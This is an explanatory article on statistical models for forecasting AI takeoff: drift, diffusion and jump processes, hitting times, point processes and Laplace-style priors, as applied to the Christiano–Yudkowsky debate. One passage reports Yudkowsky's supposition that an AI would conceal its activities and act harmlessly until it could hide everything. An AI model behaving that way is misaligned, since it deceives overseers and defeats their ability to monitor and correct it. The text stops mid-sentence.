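# Statistical models for the timing of AI takeoff: gradual versus discontinuous progress

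## What do "takeoff", "gradual" and "discontinuous" mean to a forecaster?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from useful but limited to far beyond human ability. Takeoff speed refers to how long this period lasts, and guesses range from minutes to decades. Forecasters also disagree about whether progress will be gradual, with many small steps, or discontinuous, with large jumps at a few points. Anyone who predicts a date for advanced AI makes an assumption about this, knowingly or not, because extending a trend line assumes that nothing will break the trend.

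Such a date also needs a milestone, an event to forecast. The broadest one in common use is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and its *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives a more detailed definition. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Finally, AI technology such as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would qualify if it became the main driver of the transition itself.

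AI might transform the world without being an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. For example, a system that was superb at reading the scientific literature and designing experiments might be enough, even if it could do little else.

### Date, length and path

A forecaster has three separate questions to answer: when a milestone will arrive, how long takeoff will last, and whether progress will jump along the way. Answering one does little to answer the others.

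The arrival time is the date at which AI first reaches a chosen milestone, and it depends heavily on which milestone is chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the policy institute RAND, 2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

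Definitions of the length of takeoff also differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. Others measure takeoff by economic growth. Sarma and colleagues point out that the two measures can give different results if capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys them.

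Speed is also easy to confuse with discontinuity. The researcher Tom Davidson has modeled a takeoff in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimeter away.

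The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes the same distinction and illustrates jumps and their absence with older technologies. Combined with Davidson's projection, its cases fill all four corners:

| | Without a jump | With a jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Davidson's takeoff: about three years from 20% of jobs to all of them | Nuclear weapons: seven years from the discovery of fission to the bomb, with no half-working bomb on the way |
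| **Slow** | Guns: centuries of small improvements from the arquebus to the rifle | Aircraft: a sudden first powered flight, then half a century before mass air travel |

That essay describes two causes of jumps. Sometimes physics rules out a partial version, as with a fission chain reaction, which needs many components to work at once. Sometimes so few people are working on a problem that a small team can make several breakthroughs in a row. Within a few years, the Wright brothers worked out wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine and found a method of control, in a field that most inventors ignored. Many people now work on AI, so a jump there would more likely come from the nature of intelligence itself, if partial versions do very little without some missing piece.

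### How big is a jump?

A discontinuity is an advance that puts a measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is usually given as the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain, a method from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. If a measure had been rising by *r* points a year and a single advance lifts it by *d* points, the size is *d*/*r* years. Computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007.

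The hard part of this calculation is choosing *r*, and AI Impacts admits to using judgment about how to extend the past trend. It also excludes measures that start from zero. Otherwise, the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, despite being unimportant. Feedback loops also fall outside the definition. If AI helps to build better AI, each step may come only slightly faster than the last, which is not strictly a discontinuity, but the later steps could come so fast that the difference would hardly matter to people living through them.

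Whether an advance counts as a jump depends first on the metric. Suppose an AI must get 20 steps right in a row to finish a task, and its accuracy on each step rises by five percentage points a year, from 80% to 85%, 90% and 95%. Its chance of finishing the task then goes from 1% to 4%, 12% and 36%. Although per-step accuracy rose steadily, the last year's gain in task completion equals more than four years of progress at the average pace of the two years before. Something similar seems to happen in real measurements. Sarma and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who found that apparently sudden abilities in language models improved smoothly when they scored the probability the model assigned to the right answer instead of marking answers right or wrong.

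How abrupt progress looks also depends on the scale used to measure it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the takeoff debate, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In its fifth year it goes from about 8 to 24, and a minor journal might publish a paper about it. In its seventh it goes from 73 to 219 and transforms society. The later gain is nine times as large in IQ points, but the two gains are equal on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples and the AI's growth is a straight line.

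Changing a graph's time scale has a similar effect. World output over the past 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, but on a graph marked in millennia the industrial revolution looks like a sudden jump. In Alexander's graph of British output alone over a shorter period, the revolution is hard to find.

The horizontal axis is the choice that forecasters most often leave unstated. Training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model, has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010, according to figures that Sarma and colleagues collect. Suppose the growth is fivefold a year, and a test score rises by 10 points with every fivefold increase. If a company multiplies its compute by 25 in one year, the score rises by 20 points, which is two years of progress on a graph against time but still on trend on a graph against compute. If compute instead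 stays flat for a year and a better training method adds 10 points, the score stays on trend against time but rises vertically on the compute graph.

The claim that AI progress is continuous is incomplete unless it specifies the measure, the scale and the axis. Predicting when a milestone will arrive ultimately requires a forecast in calendar time. A forecaster who plots progress against compute because the trend is smoother also needs to forecast how fast compute will grow, and any break in that growth will affect the predicted dates.

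### The argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Much of this vocabulary took shape in a dispute between two researchers. One of them, Paul Christiano, set out the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A companion version has an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown, and doubling in one year takes 100%.

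Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. If both hold, weaker systems will have transformed the world before the strongest ones exist. He thinks this pattern has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He thinks the best counterargument comes from evolution, where a modest change in brains separates chimpanzees from humans, who can build reactors. He replies that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers will be selecting for usefulness all along.

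Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, went through the essay line by line in a published exchange with Christiano in September 2021. The article *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* calls the two sides gradualist and catastrophist. Gradualists expect AI to improve by steps like past ones, so that the world economy is already growing wildly by the time AGI arrives. Catastrophists expect a sharp break near general intelligence. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone fell over dead within seconds.

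Yudkowsky grants that some part of the run-up will always look continuous. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, its uranium pile was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those prototypes did not fly 80% slower. He rejects the inference that nearly the same technology must have nearly the same effect. Chimpanzees, he argues, have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. He reads human evolution as evidence that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

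He also does not expect weaker AI to affect economic output much, because regulators can keep a working self-driving car off the road for years. And an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing alarming until it could hide everything.

Christiano and Yudkowsky can therefore agree that inputs grow smoothly and still disagree about how the effects will grow. Christiano's argument depends mostly on his second premise. Yudkowsky's examples prove that this premise sometimes fails, but not how often. Alexander notes that each side chooses comparisons that suit it, with Yudkowsky citing nuclear weapons and Bitcoin and Christiano citing ships and chess engines. AI Impacts looked for jumps across many technologies and judged large ones to be rare. The disagreement is also less absolute than the labels suggest, since Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano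 gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

A weakness of the doubling test is that people often read it as a test for jumps, when it measures how long doublings take. Suppose each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before: eight years, then four, two and one. That economy passes Christiano's test and its curve has no jump, yet every later doubling would in principle fit into a single further year. An economy whose growth climbs smoothly from 3% a year to several hundred percent over a few months fails the test, although its curve has no jump either.

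The exchange is a poor guide to when either man now expects such AI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). Yudkowsky co-wrote the statement *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which declined to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

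### Probabilities for a date

Forecasters who are honest about their uncertainty give a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of probability over all the possible dates or lengths, rather than a single date or length. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives one for the time between AI that can handle 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that plainly outdoes the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He puts a 25% chance on less than one year, 50% on less than four and 75% on less than ten.

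The median, here four years, is the point with half of the probability on either side. A tail is the probability far out at one end, such as the 25% Alexander gives to gaps of ten years or more. A median is easy to quote in a headline but leaves out much of the forecast. Someone else could share Alexander's median and give only a 2% chance to a gap of under one year, and the two would have very different reasons to prepare for a sudden takeoff.

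The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Alexander's figures give the gap a 25% chance of closing in its first year. Of the remaining 75 percentage points, 25 fall in the next three years, so a gap that survives the first year has about a 13% chance of closing in each of those three. A gap still open after four years has a 50% chance of closing in the next six, or about 11% a year. Because the hazard rate falls over time, on these numbers a gap that has already lasted several years has a longer expected time left than a new one.

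Christiano's one in three is also a hazard rate, for the arrival of superintelligence. If it stayed constant, the chance of no superintelligence would be 67% after one year and 44% after two, so the median arrival time would fall in the second year. But Christiano gave a figure only for the coming year. A forecaster who extends it has to decide how a year without superintelligence should change the hazard for the next year. It could raise the hazard because the systems are closer to the threshold, or lower it because some part of the problem was evidently harder than it looked.

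## How does a model of progress become a probability for each date?

To put a probability on each date, a forecaster needs a model of how capability changes over time and a level of capability that counts as the milestone. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly by example in 2021, and neither wrote down such a model. David Dalrymple (davidad), a former program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, supplied one in a comment of ten short points on the published debate. The comment expresses the dispute in standard probability theory, so a reader can work out what each side should believe about a given year.

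### Drift, diffusion and jumps

davidad assumes that a person's detailed beliefs about the future amount to a stochastic differential equation, a rule for how something changes from moment to moment with chance included. The chance comes from a Lévy process, named after the French mathematician Paul Lévy. This is a random path whose movements in separate periods are independent of each other, and whose movements in periods of equal length have the same probabilities. Someone who tosses a coin every minute and steps left or right accordingly traces a path with the same two properties. A Lévy process is the continuous-time version of that walk.

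In the simplest case, capability itself is the Lévy process. Write X(t) for capability after t years, starting from zero. By a theorem called the Lévy–Itô decomposition, X(t) is the sum of three independent parts:

X(t) = μt + σB(t) + S(t)

The first part, μt, is the drift, a steady movement of μ units a year. The second, σB(t), is the diffusion, where B(t) is Brownian motion, a random path that is jagged but has no breaks. Over t years, the diffusion changes capability by an amount that follows a bell curve centered on zero with variance σ²t. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The last part, S(t), is the sum of all the jumps so far. If jumps of size J arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, S(t) grows by λJ a year on average, with a variance of λJ² a year. The full theorem also covers paths with infinitely many tiny jumps in every period,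 which require a correction term to keep the sum finite, but such paths aren't needed in this debate.

The model represents a milestone such as transformative AI as a threshold, a. The hitting time T is the first time X(t) is at least a, and the forecast is the probability distribution of T.

In davidad's account, gradualists think the jump term is negligible, while catastrophists think the diffusion term is negligible. A term is negligible if deleting it from the right model would barely change the hitting times.

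This also explains why the two sides disagreed about whether the history of ships or chess engines matters. Diffusions with the same drift differ only in a single number, the noise level, and any long record of steady progress gives some idea of what values are normal. In *Forecasting Technological Progress*, the economist François Lafond brings together a decade of work on time-series models of performance curves, which track how technologies improve, and a gradualist can reasonably hope to learn about AI from such curves. Jump processes differ much more from one another, because each has its own rate and range of jump sizes. A rare, large jump may also leave no trace in the data before it happens. If jumps come once a decade on average, a given decade has a 37% chance of containing none.

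### Two forecasts with the same average

Suppose that a milestone is ten units of capability away and that capability rises by one unit a year on average. People who expect gradual progress and people who expect discontinuous progress could both accept this and still give very different probabilities of reaching the milestone next year.

Let the gradualist use drift and diffusion only, with μ = 1 and σ² = 10. The hitting time of Brownian motion with drift follows a distribution called the inverse Gaussian, with density

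f(t) = a / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(a − μt)² / (2σ²t))

Its mean is a/μ and its variance is aσ²/μ³. Here the mean is 10 years and the variance is 10 × 10 = 100, so the standard deviation is also 10 years. The chance that the milestone has arrived by year t is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((μt − a) / (σ√t)) + exp(2μa/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + a) / (σ√t))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The first term is the chance that capability is above the threshold at time t. The second adds the paths that crossed the threshold earlier and have since fallen back below it.

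The catastrophist drops both drift and diffusion, and waits for a single jump of ten units, which arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year. Average progress is still 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit a year, and the variance is still 0.1 × 10² = 10. The hitting time now follows the exponential distribution:

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

The jump time has a mean and standard deviation of 1/λ, or 10 years, the same as the diffusion. The medians are also close, at 6.8 years for the diffusion and 6.9 for the jump, so a reader could barely tell the two forecasts apart from these three statistics.

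In the first year, though, the jump has a probability of 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. In the diffusion model, capability must gain ten units to reach the threshold, but the expected gain in a year is one unit, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. The chance that capability ends the year above the threshold is 0.22%, and the chance that it crosses it but ends the year below is 0.19%. The total is about 0.4%, less than a twentieth of the jump model's probability.

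The table gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of each year, for these two forecasts and for a second pair with much less variance.

| By the end of year | Diffusion, variance 10 | One ten-unit jump, rate 0.1 | Diffusion, variance 1 | One-unit jumps, rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 9.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 18.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 36.5% | 39.3% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
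| 10 | 66.8% | 63.2% | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| 20 | 88.5% | 86.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% |

In the first pair, the jump model gives the higher chance of arrival up to year six, and the diffusion model does from year seven until after year thirty. Which of the two has "shorter timelines" therefore depends on the year.

The hazard rates differ even more. The jump's hazard is 9.5% every year, while the diffusion's starts near zero, climbs to about 13% in the fifth year and then slowly declines toward 5%. The decline occurs because a diffusion that still hasn't reached the threshold after decades has probably moved far away from it.

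davidad noticed that each side in the debate accused the other of overestimating rare events. Gradualists thought that catastrophists expected too many breakthroughs, as if someone facing a high wall would sooner tunnel through it in one go than work their way over it, holding on to each bit of height they gained. davidad suggests that this habit may have shown itself in a string of unprofitable investments in physical-technology startups. Catastrophists thought that gradualists were too confident that ordinary variation would produce something exceptional, such as an adequate replacement for Steve Jobs. On davidad's reading these complaints do not conflict, since each is about the term in the equation that the other side relies on.

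The diffusion in the matched example has an unrealistically large variance. With a variance of 10 a year, capability falls in 38% of years, and after five years there is still about a one-in-four chance that it is lower than at the start. The best available AI seldom gets worse. The hitting time depends only on the highest level reached, so the dates would be exactly the same if the diffusion instead described the quality of successive attempts and capability were the best attempt so far. But each attempt would then have to build on the latest one, however poor, and real developers build on the best one. Few gradualists would choose a variance this large. The diffusion with variance 1 is closer to what they describe, and its chance of arrival within five years is under 2%.

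### Small jumps look like diffusion

The last two columns of the table come from a continuous model and a pure jump model. The continuous path has a drift of one unit a year and a variance of 1. The other path moves only in jumps of one unit, which arrive once a year on average. Reaching the milestone takes ten jumps, so the hitting time is the waiting time for the tenth jump, which follows a gamma distribution. Both hitting times have a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of √10, about 3.2 years. Their medians are 9.5 and 9.7 years, and the two columns differ by at most two percentage points in any year.

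The reason is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent amounts tends toward a bell curve. When the threshold is many jumps away, the forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the average and variance of the jumps' sizes.

This matters because AI progress visibly happens in jumps. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay that defends expecting continuous progress, objected that nobody builds a continuum of AI systems. OpenAI went from its language model GPT-2 to GPT-3 in one step, and from the image generator DALL-E to DALL-E 2 in another. The commenter concluded that the gradual and discontinuous views differ only in how discrete they take progress to be. The arithmetic supports this and gives a way to measure discreteness, as the size of a typical large jump divided by the distance still to go.

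In an intermediate case, jumps of five units arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, so progress still averages one unit a year and the milestone takes two jumps. The chance of reaching it in the first year is 1.8%, far below the single jump's 9.5% but far above anything in the last two columns. Once the first jump has happened, the chance of reaching the milestone in the following year is 18%.

Davidad's test for a negligible term also gives a misleading result for the model with one-unit jumps. Deleting the jump term from that model leaves capability at zero forever, so by the test the jumps are essential and the model is catastrophist. Yet a gradualist could replace the jumps with a drift and a diffusion of the same mean and variance and get almost the same dates. A better test is whether this replacement changes the hitting times much. When the threshold is ten units away, one-unit jumps are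 negligible by this test and ten-unit jumps are not. The classification can also change as capability nears the threshold. A one-unit jump is small when ten units remain but large enough to cross the threshold when one remains, so two forecasters who agree about the distant future may later disagree about the final year.

### What five years of progress changes

Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year does not specify how the next year's chance should change if superintelligence doesn't arrive. The answer depends on the model. For the first pair, the table shows the chance that the milestone arrives in the sixth year after five years without it, depending on what else the forecaster knows.

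| What the forecaster knows after five years | Diffusion, variance 10 | One ten-unit jump |
|---|---|---|
| Capability has risen by five units | 18% | 9.5% |
| Only that the milestone has not arrived | 13% | 9.5% |
| Capability has not risen at all | 0.4% | 9.5% |

In the diffusion model, if capability has advanced five units after five years, five units remain. The mean remaining time is 5 years and the median is 2.6, so the expected arrival is still ten years after the start. If capability has not moved in those five years, the whole forecast shifts five years later.

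The exponential distribution has no memory. After five years the jump is still 10 years away on average, with a median of 6.9, and the expected date has moved from year 10 to year 15. Nothing short of the jump itself affects it, which is how a catastrophist can watch AI models improve for years without revising a forecast. (This takes the rate of 0.1 as known. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should lower the estimate somewhat after a long wait.)

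Taken literally, the single-jump model is refuted by five units of progress, because it holds capability at zero until the jump. A defender would have to argue that the five units measured something else, such as skill at tests, and that the capability the milestone depends on has not changed. That could well be true, but it makes the model very hard to test, because any improvement short of the milestone can be dismissed in the same way. The diffusion model instead assumes that the measured units track progress toward the milestone. If they have little to do with it, the model's 18% is precise but is not a sound estimate for the milestone.

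### Keeping both terms

A forecaster can also keep both terms, and davidad suspects that Yudkowsky believes this mixed model. Yudkowsky makes the same dull predictions as everyone else where ordinary trends dominate, adds that trends sometimes break upward, and gives those dull predictions almost no weight for AGI. These positions are consistent under the mixed model.

For an illustration, take the diffusion with a drift of 1 and a variance of 1, and add a 0.05-a-year rate of a jump large enough to reach the milestone from anywhere. The chance of arrival by year t is one minus the chance that both routes have failed, or

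P(T ≤ t) = 1 − (1 − F(t)) × exp(−0.05t)

where F(t) is the chance for the diffusion alone. This comes to 4.9% in the first year, 23.5% within five years and 73% within ten, with a median of 7.8 years. The two routes matter at different times. Almost all of the probability in the first five years comes from the jump, since the diffusion alone would give only 1.7%. Later the ordinary trend takes over, and by year ten it would probably have been enough on its own.

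The probability that no jump occurs in five years is exp(−0.25), or 78%. In that case, a believer in this mixed model and a gradualist with the same drift will have made identical, correct predictions about every benchmark. This helps explain why Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find near-term predictions to bet on. Accurate predictions of next year's test scores are evidence about drift and diffusion, but they provide little evidence about a jump that neither forecaster expected by then.

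### Feedback and changing conditions

The strongest assumption in a plain Lévy process is that increments are independent, so a great advance this year has no effect on the odds of another next year. That is hard to believe of technology. Astral Codex Ten describes the economist Robin Hanson's picture of AI as a gradual revolution like the industrial one, in which each invention gives people a starting point for the next, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railroad. Later progress depends on earlier progress even in this gradualist account, and the dependence would be much stronger if AI took over a large part of AI research.

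davidad's full proposal avoids the problem, because in it the Lévy process only drives the equation and is not the capability itself. The drift, the noise and the jumps may all depend on the current state of the world. One of davidad's examples is deterministic exponential growth, in which capability rises each year by a fixed percentage of its current level. That is not a Lévy process, although its logarithm is one, consisting of drift and nothing else. A small amount of feedback is enough to move the dates a great deal. If progress starts at one unit a year and speeds up by 0.2 units a year for every unit gained, a smooth path without noise covers the ten units in 5.5 years instead of ten.

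The formulas above no longer hold for an equation this general, so a forecaster usually has to simulate many random paths and count how many have crossed the threshold by each date. More seriously, an equation whose terms can depend on anything rules out very little. The clear contrast between the two sides comes from the simple version, which leaves out feedback, a large part of what they were arguing about.

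The general version still assumes that the past affects the future only through the present state, and that the rules do not change with the calendar. These conditions are not very restrictive if the state includes everything relevant, such as the stock of chips, the money available and the number of researchers. They are restrictive if the state is only a single capability score. For example, if investment ran out in 2030, a model with one score and a constant drift could not represent the change, and the forecaster would have to add investment to the state or let the drift vary by date.

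### Nobody observes the state

X(t) is the quantity that determines whether the milestone has arrived, not a benchmark score, and it may be unknown until after the event. Another remark in the discussion of *Continuity Assumptions* is that people can sometimes recognize a process as continuous only afterward, once they know which variable to track.

Uncertainty about where the threshold lies can produce exactly the catastrophist's forecast, even without a jump. Suppose that capability rises by exactly one unit a year, with no noise or jumps, and that the forecaster's uncertainty about the distance to the threshold follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten units. The hitting time then follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten years. The chance of arrival is 9.5% in the first year, and it stays at 9.5% in each later year that begins without an arrival.

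Readers therefore cannot tell from a forecaster's probability for each date whether the forecaster expects smooth progress or jumps, but the two beliefs call for different research. If progress is smooth and the threshold is unknown, finding the threshold is useful. In Yudkowsky's example of the Chicago reactor, physicists who understood chain reactions could calculate how close the uranium pile was to its critical point. Forecasters could not make a similar calculation for a truly random jump.

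The split between diffusion and jumps also depends on how time is measured. *Continuity Assumptions* considers AlphaGo and AlphaZero, game-playing systems from Google DeepMind whose arrival looked like a jump. The jump shrinks considerably when progress is plotted against something like the effort spent on learning instead of the date. In the exact counterpart from probability theory, a Brownian motion run on a clock that leaps forward at random moments is a jump process in calendar time. The clock would leap in this way if a developer suddenly spent ten times as much on computation.

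### A threshold makes any path look sudden

The answer to "has transformative AI arrived?" switches from no to yes at the hitting time, whether X(t) crossed the threshold gradually or in a jump. davidad remarks that creating such a break is more or less the point of defining a milestone. A sudden change in the answer is therefore no evidence of a jump in the underlying path. The essay *discontinuous paths* gives an example in which people would experience a real break. Suppose that an advanced civilization kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby. Humans could gradually improve their lock-picking tools for years without getting any nanotechnology, until one slightly better pick gave them all of it at once. The same event would be part of a gradual path in lock-picking and a discontinuity in nanotechnology.

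A single threshold gives a date but no takeoff speed. To estimate the speed, a forecaster needs a second threshold, such as superintelligence, and the time between reaching the first and reaching the second. Without jumps, capability has to pass through every level in between. With a drift of 1 and a variance of 1, reaching a second threshold two units above the first takes another two years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 years. A jump can cross both thresholds at once. For example, a ten-unit jump from 4 to 14 crosses thresholds at 10 and 12. Two forecasters could therefore assign the same probabilities to the first date while one expects takeoff to last two years and the other expects it to be instantaneous.

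## What do point-process models assume about breakthroughs?

The single-jump forecast above assumed a known rate of one jump per decade. Nobody knows the rate for AI, and it may change as companies spend more or as one success leads to another. Point processes, which model when separate events occur, are the usual tool for such problems. Their main component is the intensity, λ(t), the hazard rate of the next event at time t, given all the events so far.

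### A constant rate

In the simplest case, the Poisson process, the intensity is a fixed number λ. The chance of exactly n events in t years is then

P(n) = (λt)ⁿ × exp(−λt) / n!

According to *Queues Driven by Hawkes Processes* (2017), this model suits events that do not influence one another. Like the single jump, it has no memory, so past breakthroughs neither warn a forecaster of the next one nor make it arrive sooner.

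Chance alone still produces clusters. If breakthroughs come once a year on average, a decade has a 57% chance of containing at least one calendar year with three or more. On average, nearly four of the ten years have none. A historian could easily mistake these clusters and gaps for changes in the underlying rate of breakthroughs.

A point process gives only the dates of events, so a separate model is needed for how much each event adds to capability. The choice of that model matters a great deal when large events are rare. Suppose there are two breakthroughs a year with an average size of one unit, and the milestone requires a single breakthrough of at least ten units. If sizes follow an exponential distribution, a breakthrough that large occurs about once in 11,000 years. If the chance of a size above x is instead (1 + x/2)⁻³, which gives the same average but a heavier tail, it occurs about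 once in 108 years. Under both assumptions, roughly one breakthrough in eight is larger than two units, so ten years of records would seldom be enough to tell which is right.

The dates of breakthroughs don't show whether progress is gradual. A point process is compatible with gradual progress as long as the events are many and small, because their sum then behaves much like drift and diffusion.

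### A rate that nobody knows

Forecasters usually have to estimate λ from a few events, or from none. The standard method starts with a gamma distribution over possible values of λ. Its two parameters work like imaginary past data, r events in s years. After n real events in T years, the distribution is still a gamma, now with r + n events in s + T years. The average estimate of the rate is (r + n) / (s + T), and the chance of no event in the next t years is

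((s + T) / (s + T + t))^(r + n)

The true rate is constant here, but the forecaster's estimate of it changes. The estimate falls with every year without a breakthrough, so a long wait makes one look less likely. It rises when a breakthrough happens. With r = 1, the first breakthrough after a long wait doubles the estimate.

An event rate estimated from only a few events is very uncertain. With a prior equivalent to no data, three events in 30 years give a 95% range from one event in 48 years to one in 4. Thirty events in 300 years narrow that range to between one in 15 and one in 7. For an event that has not happened in 70 years, a prior equivalent to one event in almost no time gives a range from one in about 2,800 years to one in 19.

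The starting assumptions matter most when events are few. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows this with large earthquakes in Chile. Using only the last three earthquakes, the chance of no further one in the next seven and a half years was 38% under one reasonable starting assumption and 24% under another. With 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, the two figures were 44% and 40%. AGI has no past occurrences, so a forecast of its timing depends mostly on the starting assumption.

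### Laplace's rule from a 1956 start

Laplace's rule of succession is the oldest way to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. It treats time as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After S successes in N trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (S + 1) / (N + 2).

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt at AGI, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of ten more failures is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 12%.

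The best-known forecast of this type, Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), begins by rejecting this calculation. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Under that rule, with one-year trials, the Dartmouth researchers should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. With one-month trials, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

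Sevilla and Erdil removed the dependence on trial length by moving to continuous time. If an event has not happened in T years, their rule gives a chance of t / (T + t) that it happens in the next t years, which is 12.5% for AGI in the next ten years. They warn that the rule still performs poorly when T is small and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

A reader of Open Philanthropy's post announcing the report pointed out that the trial length hardly matters any more, since daily and yearly trials now give almost the same answer. Davidson agreed but replied that the answers converge only after so much time that Laplace's rule strongly implies AGI should already exist. With yearly trials, the rule gave a 98.6% chance of AGI within the 70 years that have now passed without it, so the rule is a weak basis for forecasting the next ten years.

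### A rate that depends on inputs

The constant rate is hard to defend for AI, because companies now put far more money, people and computation into it than anyone did in 1956. Point-process regression lets the intensity depend on such inputs. One common form is

λ(t) = λ₀ × C(t)^b

where C(t) is training compute relative to today's and b measures how strongly the rate responds to it. To estimate λ₀ and b, a statistician looks for the values that give the highest likelihood, which is the product of the intensities at the dates of past events, multiplied by exp(−∫λ(t)dt) over the whole period. A good fit has a high intensity when events happened and a low one when they did not.

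Suppose the rate is now 0.05 a year and compute grows fivefold each year. If b is zero, the chance of an event is 4.9% in the first year and 39% within ten years. The chances rise to 5.3% and 71% if b is 0.1, and to 5.7% and 98% if b is 0.2. The forecasts therefore differ little for next year but widely over the decade. Estimating b well enough to choose between them takes many events. With five breakthroughs in 15 years and a true rate that was constant, the standard error of b would be about 0.06, so the data could not rule out 0.1.

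In this model, breakthroughs cluster after surges in the inputs, and they accelerate if the inputs grow and b is positive. Forecasters get some warning that the rate is about to rise, because they can watch companies build data centers, but they can't tell from this when a breakthrough will come.

Davidson's version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute ever used to develop an AI system as one trial. This measures time by compute growth instead of by the calendar, so trials happen more often when compute grows faster. *Random Time Changes for Stochastic Processes* (2007) describes this kind of change of time scale.

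We can use Davidson's figures to see how far this moves the answer. The count begins with the compute that one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹, and OpenAI had spent around $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3, for a total increase of about 10¹⁷·⁷. If the largest training run has grown another thousandfold since then, the total is 10²⁰·⁷. If it grows by a further factor of 10^g, the continuous form of Laplace's rule gives a chance of g / (20.7 + g).

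| Growth of the largest training run | Chance of AGI in the next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Twofold a year | 1.4% | 13% |
| Threefold a year | 2.3% | 19% |
| Fivefold a year | 3.3% | 25% |

If compute doubles each year, the result is almost the same as when time is measured in calendar years, because on these figures compute has roughly doubled each year on average since 1956. The result changes only if future growth is faster or slower than that average. Fivefold annual growth doubles the ten-year probability, but after ten years a training run would be about ten million times larger than today's, which companies would struggle to afford.

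The starting point matters even more than the growth rate. Davidson also considers starting the count only at 10²¹ operations, a rough estimate of what a human brain does in two weeks, reasoning that developers would need at least that much to run and debug an AGI. Today's largest run would then be about 5.5 powers of ten past the start, and fivefold growth would give a ten-year chance of 56%. The same rule gives chances from 12% to 56%, depending on what counts as a trial and when the trials began.

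### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In his report, Davidson tries to constrain these choices by asking what someone should believe in 2021 if they had been in isolation since 1956. Each year, this person learns only the inputs to AI research and that nobody has built AGI. AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

The model is about the first success in a series of trials, and it has four inputs: the start date, the definition of a trial, the probability that the first trial succeeds, and the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is

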